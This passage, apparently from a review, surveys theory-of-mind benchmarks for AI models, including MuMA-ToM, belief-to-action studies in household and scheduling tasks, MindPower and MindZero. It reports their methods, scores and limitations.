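Shi and colleagues also split the information in MuMA-ToM between the text and the video. One may contain the conversation and the other what happened afterwards, so a model has to connect them, whereas in MMToM-QA both cover the whole search. Eighteen people answered 90 of the MuMA-ToM questions, and three people answered each one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

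| | Overall | Belief | Social goal | Belief about a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| LIMP | 76.6 | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 52.8 | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 |
| BIP-ALM | 33.9 | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 |

The models did best on questions about beliefs. Most could answer questions that assumed the person was helping, but they consistently struggled with questions that assumed the person was hindering. BIP-ALM, the inverse-planning method from MMToM-QA, scored no better than chance because it cannot represent one person's attitude to another's goal.

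Shi and colleagues' own method, LIMP (language model-based inverse multi-agent planning), extends BIP-ALM to two people. It works in ordinary language and needs no further training.

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro lists what each person does and says in the video, and GPT-4o does the same for the text.
2. GPT-4o combines the two lists and fills in gaps. If the video only shows someone grabbing an object, the text may reveal that it was juice. GPT-4o also works out where things were at the start, for example that a carrot someone took from the fridge was in the fridge.
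3. For each answer option, GPT-4o writes out a complete hypothesis $H$, which covers the person's belief, their social goal and what they think the other person wants.
4. GPT-4o estimates how likely each of the person's actions and remarks would be if the hypothesis were true, and the program multiplies the results.

In symbols,

$$P(H \mid \text{all events}) \propto P(H) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a^t \mid \text{events before } t, H)\; \pi(u^t \mid \text{events before } t, H)$$

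where $a^t$ is what the person does at step $t$ and $u^t$ is what they say. Suppose someone puts a potato in the fridge and then tells a housemate who wants it that it is in there. GPT-4o rates the action as compatible with hindering the housemate but the remark as very unlikely, so the remark counts heavily against that hypothesis.

Recognising the actions correctly isn't enough. GPT-4o scored 50.6% from the original material and only 53.2% when the researchers gave it a correct list of actions. LIMP scored 76.6%, but only 55.3% without its inverse-planning step. Shi and colleagues explain that language models are much better at producing a lie that suits a given goal than at noticing that someone else is lying. Results on BigToM show the same imbalance between forward and backward questions.

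More recent methods have closed most of the gap with human performance. Liao and colleagues' PIP-ToM method, using GPT-4o, scored 92.56% on MuMA-ToM. Social goals remained its weakest category at 84.33%, which fell to 67.67% when the researchers removed the method's structured description of what each answer claims. Matching the options to the evidence was enough to answer 76% of the questions about another person's goal correctly, compared with 96.67% for the full method, whereas matching almost never failed on MMToM-QA's belief questions. However, the fixed rules in UserHarness do about as well on MuMA-ToM overall, so a near-human score doesn't show how a system reached its answers.

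In MuMA-ToM, a program generated the people's actions and remarks, and each person has one of three clear attitudes to the other. In a real home, somebody may help half-heartedly, tell a white lie or not listen, and the test has no questions about these behaviors.

### From a belief to a finished task

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens after a model has inferred a belief. It uses two existing tasks, household collaboration and meeting scheduling, in which a program can check the outcome. It gives different people different information and scores five things separately. One of its teaching examples shows what these are. Alice and Bob start in a library with a book on a shelf. Bob picks it up and carries it into the study, where Alice sees him holding it. She goes back to the library, and he puts the book on a bench.

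| What they score | In the example |
|---|---|
| World | The book is on the bench. |
| Access | Alice has seen it on the shelf and in Bob's hands. |
| Belief | Alice thinks that Bob still has it. |
| Decision | If Alice has to fetch the book, she will look for Bob. |
| Execution | Someone sends Alice to fetch it, and she succeeds or fails. |

The model reads the whole story, including events that Alice missed. Each question is a separate request, so a mistake about who saw what can't carry over into the answer about belief. In some versions the researchers supply the correct evidence, and in others the correct beliefs. If a model does badly on its own but well with the evidence supplied, it had trouble working out who saw what. If it still fails when given the correct beliefs, it has trouble using them.

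The household task, C-WAH, is based on Watch-And-Help and runs in VirtualHome. Yin and colleagues used 43 setups in seven houses and paused the action at 218 points to ask questions. They tested three Qwen3.5 models with reasoning off and three commercial models with medium reasoning. The scores are percentages.

| Model | World | Access | Belief | Belief, evidence supplied | Decision | Task completed | Task completed, beliefs supplied |
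|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.1 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.6 | 24.2 | 60.3 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3 | 42.3 | 62.8 | 91.4 | 82.1 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 92.3 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0 | 86.5 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 83.9 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 86.2 | 92.5 | 97.5 |

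All six models tracked where things were, but most scored lower on the next step, identifying who had learned what. Failure to follow the objects therefore can't explain these errors. This helps with a question that the PDDL-MIND results left open, because that system's record mixed the state of the world with what the person had seen. Supplying the evidence raised the belief score by more than 20 points for Qwen3.5-27B and Claude, which suggests that working out a person's view was a large part of their difficulty. The smallest model gained only 11 points, so it also had trouble turning evidence into a current belief.

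The scores vary by kind of belief. Of the 2,852 beliefs in the test, 247 were out of date, like Alice's belief about the book. Gemini got 94% of these right, GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, Claude 64%, Qwen3.5-27B 40% and the two smaller models less than 10%. Another 1,159 concerned objects whose location the person didn't know. Claude got 598 of these wrong, which was nearly three-quarters of its errors on beliefs. MMToM-QA can't reveal this weakness because in all its answers, the person either thinks an object is in a place or thinks it isn't.

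When the researchers supplied the correct beliefs, every model got at least 99% of the decisions right. This was an easy task, because the request asks where a named person thinks a named object is, and the supplied beliefs already include the answer. Without them, the decision is close to a question about where the person believes one object is. Yet at 26 of the 218 points, Gemini gave a completely correct set of beliefs in one request and the wrong location in another, so it evidently didn't always apply beliefs it could work out when asked directly.

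Completing the task is harder because the model has to run the collaboration. It can assign someone to fetch an object, pass on information or have someone explore, with a limit of 20 decisions. With a correct account of people's beliefs, Qwen3.5-27B completed 30 of 40 tasks, up from 22. The same information made little difference to the 9-billion-parameter model, which completed two tasks without it and one with it. In 35 of its 40 attempts, the smaller model never assigned anyone to fetch an object, and it issued more than 1,600 commands to explore.

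High completion rates don't prove that a model tracks beliefs either. Yin and colleagues ran three simple scripts on all 43 setups. A script that relied on people's beliefs completed 42, and one that explored first completed 39, about as many as the commercial models. A script that relied on the true locations completed only 13. Much of that failure comes from the rules, under which an assignment works only if it names the place where the person already thinks the object is, even though a real housemate would look in whichever cupboard you mentioned.

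In another part of the experiment, someone carried an object to its destination, and the model then had to say what each person believed. When the researchers chose the route, every delivery succeeded, but neither Claude nor any of the three Qwen models got all the beliefs right in any of the 35 setups. When Claude chose the route itself, it got them all right in 71% of setups. Gemini got all the beliefs right in every setup, whether it or the researchers chose the route. What a person notices depends on which rooms they walk through, and most of the models apparently failed to account for this.

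### Scheduling with private information

In the scheduling task, CalBench, five people have to fit five meetings into 16 time slots. Each calendar entry is free, movable with a penalty, or fixed. Everyone first announces their calendar to the group. Two people then learn that one of their movable commitments can't be moved. In the public version they tell everyone, and in the private version they tell only one colleague. The model has to produce the schedule with the lowest penalty from each person's point of view.

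In one case, B learns that a commitment in slot 8 is now fixed and tells only D. The others still think they can move it for a penalty of 1. Given that belief, A's best schedule puts a meeting with B in slot 8, so this is the correct answer for A even though the schedule would fail in reality. Qwen3.5-27B correctly proposed this schedule for A, C and E, but also proposed it for B, who knew that it couldn't work.

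Here some models' accuracy on beliefs differed from their accuracy on plans. Yin and colleagues count a set of beliefs as correct only if all 80 calendar entries are right. On the stories where every model gave complete answers, Claude got all 455 sets right but produced the best schedule in only 309 cases (67.9%). Qwen3.5-9B did better on schedules than on beliefs, getting 66 sets of beliefs right and producing the best schedule in 227 cases. Gemini produced the best schedule every time.

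Many of the errors in schedules are ordinary failures of optimisation. On a matched set of 335 schedules, Claude got 232 right by itself and 283 when the prompt contained the correct beliefs in symbols. The remaining 52 errors can't come from misjudging what anyone knew. When the beliefs were supplied as text, 43 of Claude's schedules met every constraint but were not optimal.

The scheduling score also has a loophole like those in MMToM-QA. A solver that ignored everyone's point of view and always gave the best schedule for the real calendars would be right in 466 of 485 cases. Only the other 19 cases, from six tasks, require planning from a person's point of view. Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and the two smallest models got none. Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol therefore often failed to plan from a person's point of view when they needed to, but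 19 cases are too few to rank the models.

Yin and colleagues ran each test only once, and the Qwen models couldn't reason at length, so the table isn't a fair comparison of large and small models. The paper reports no human scores. The simulated people remember everything and keep a belief until new evidence arrives. This makes the answer key exact, but a model that allowed for forgetfulness, as it should in a real home, would lose points.

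*EnactToM* (2026) supports the main finding with another set of tasks for agents that act in a simulated environment. On its hard tasks, a Gemini Pro model answered 63.3% of questions about its partners' beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. On the standard tasks, it answered 27.5% of the belief questions correctly and completed 39.2% of the tasks, so an agent can evidently finish a task without being able to say what its partner believes.

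### Agents that have to help

In the household task, the model knows the goal from the start, but an assistant usually has to notice first that something is wrong. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 590 scenes from the simulators VirtualHome and ThreeDWorld. In some scenes, a person comes back for an object that has moved, and the agent has to recognise and correct the false belief. In others, the person searches through drawers or walks around looking for something, and the agent has to infer what they want and help them get it. Some characters are children or use a wheelchair, which affects what they can reach.

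The agent watches a video and writes down what it perceives, what it and the person believe, what it wants and intends, what it decides, and finally a list of actions, such as opening the fridge. GPT-4o's accuracy on the actions was 2.91%. Its accuracy fell to 0.82% when it skipped the earlier steps, and to 0.90% when it reasoned freely instead of following them. A model the researchers trained for this task scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4o. The nine trained people who took the test did better than every model.

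Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that some errors occur because the models rely on what people typically do in a kitchen and miss what the particular person is doing. In one scene, a model may predict that the person is going to clean the kitchenware when they are looking for something that someone else has taken. But an accuracy below 3% probably exaggerates the problem, because five annotators wrote the reference actions and there is usually more than one good way to help. Telling the person where the milk is, for example, could be as useful as fetching it.

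MindZero's household experiment avoids this difficulty by measuring how much faster the person finishes with help. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the version of Watch-And-Help in which the helper must infer the goal while the person is still working. A planner turns each model's current guesses into actions, so the models differ only in how well they infer the goal. The table compares the speedups with accuracy on MMToM-QA, both in percent.

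| Model | MMToM-QA | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals | – | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with MindZero | 77.8 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with MindZero | 76.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero | 72.7 | 19.1 |

Higher scores on the questions didn't reliably mean better help. Of the three models trained with MindZero, the one with the highest accuracy on MMToM-QA gave the least help, and the one with the lowest gave the most. The least helpful model, Llama-3.2-3B, couldn't write its guesses in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on another model's mediocre guesses. It seems to have learned to make similar guesses along with the format, which would explain its weak result. But GPT-5.2 also helped slightly less than Qwen3-235B, despite scoring more than 10 points higher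 on MMToM-QA.

Helping depends on how a model handles uncertainty over time, which a two-choice question doesn't measure. Early in a task, the person may have picked up only a single plate, which fits many goals. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues allowed Qwen3-4B only one guess at a time during training and use, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. Without the part of the reward that encourages the model to keep several possibilities open, the speedup fell to 5.2%. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup because their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept turning round before it could pick anything up.

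The researchers also had 12 people from Johns Hopkins University control the main character in four household tasks. Help from untrained Qwen3-4B sped them up by 2.6%, from the MindZero version by 19.7% and from Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4%. The difference between the last two isn't significant (p = 0.24), but a test with 12 people could easily miss a real difference. This is good evidence that the help works for human players, not only for a planner. But the test measured only time saved, not whether people would want a robot to start laying the table unasked. The goals also came from a fixed set of household chores, and wrong guesses in a simulator do no physical damage.

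Unlike these experiments, *Investigating Theory of Mind Capabilities in Multimodal Large Language Models* (van Groenestijn, 2024) tried to record what people believed as they moved around a home, by asking 13 participants to think aloud. They put away objects in a simulated house, then came back to find them, and in half of the rounds the objects had moved. GPT-4o and two related models had to mark each moment when a person's belief about an object's location changed, using the video, a transcript of what the person said, or both. The results from the 94 recordings didn't establish whether the models have theory of mind. The participants' remarks are more direct evidence of their beliefs than a simulator's log, but they include only the beliefs that people put into words.
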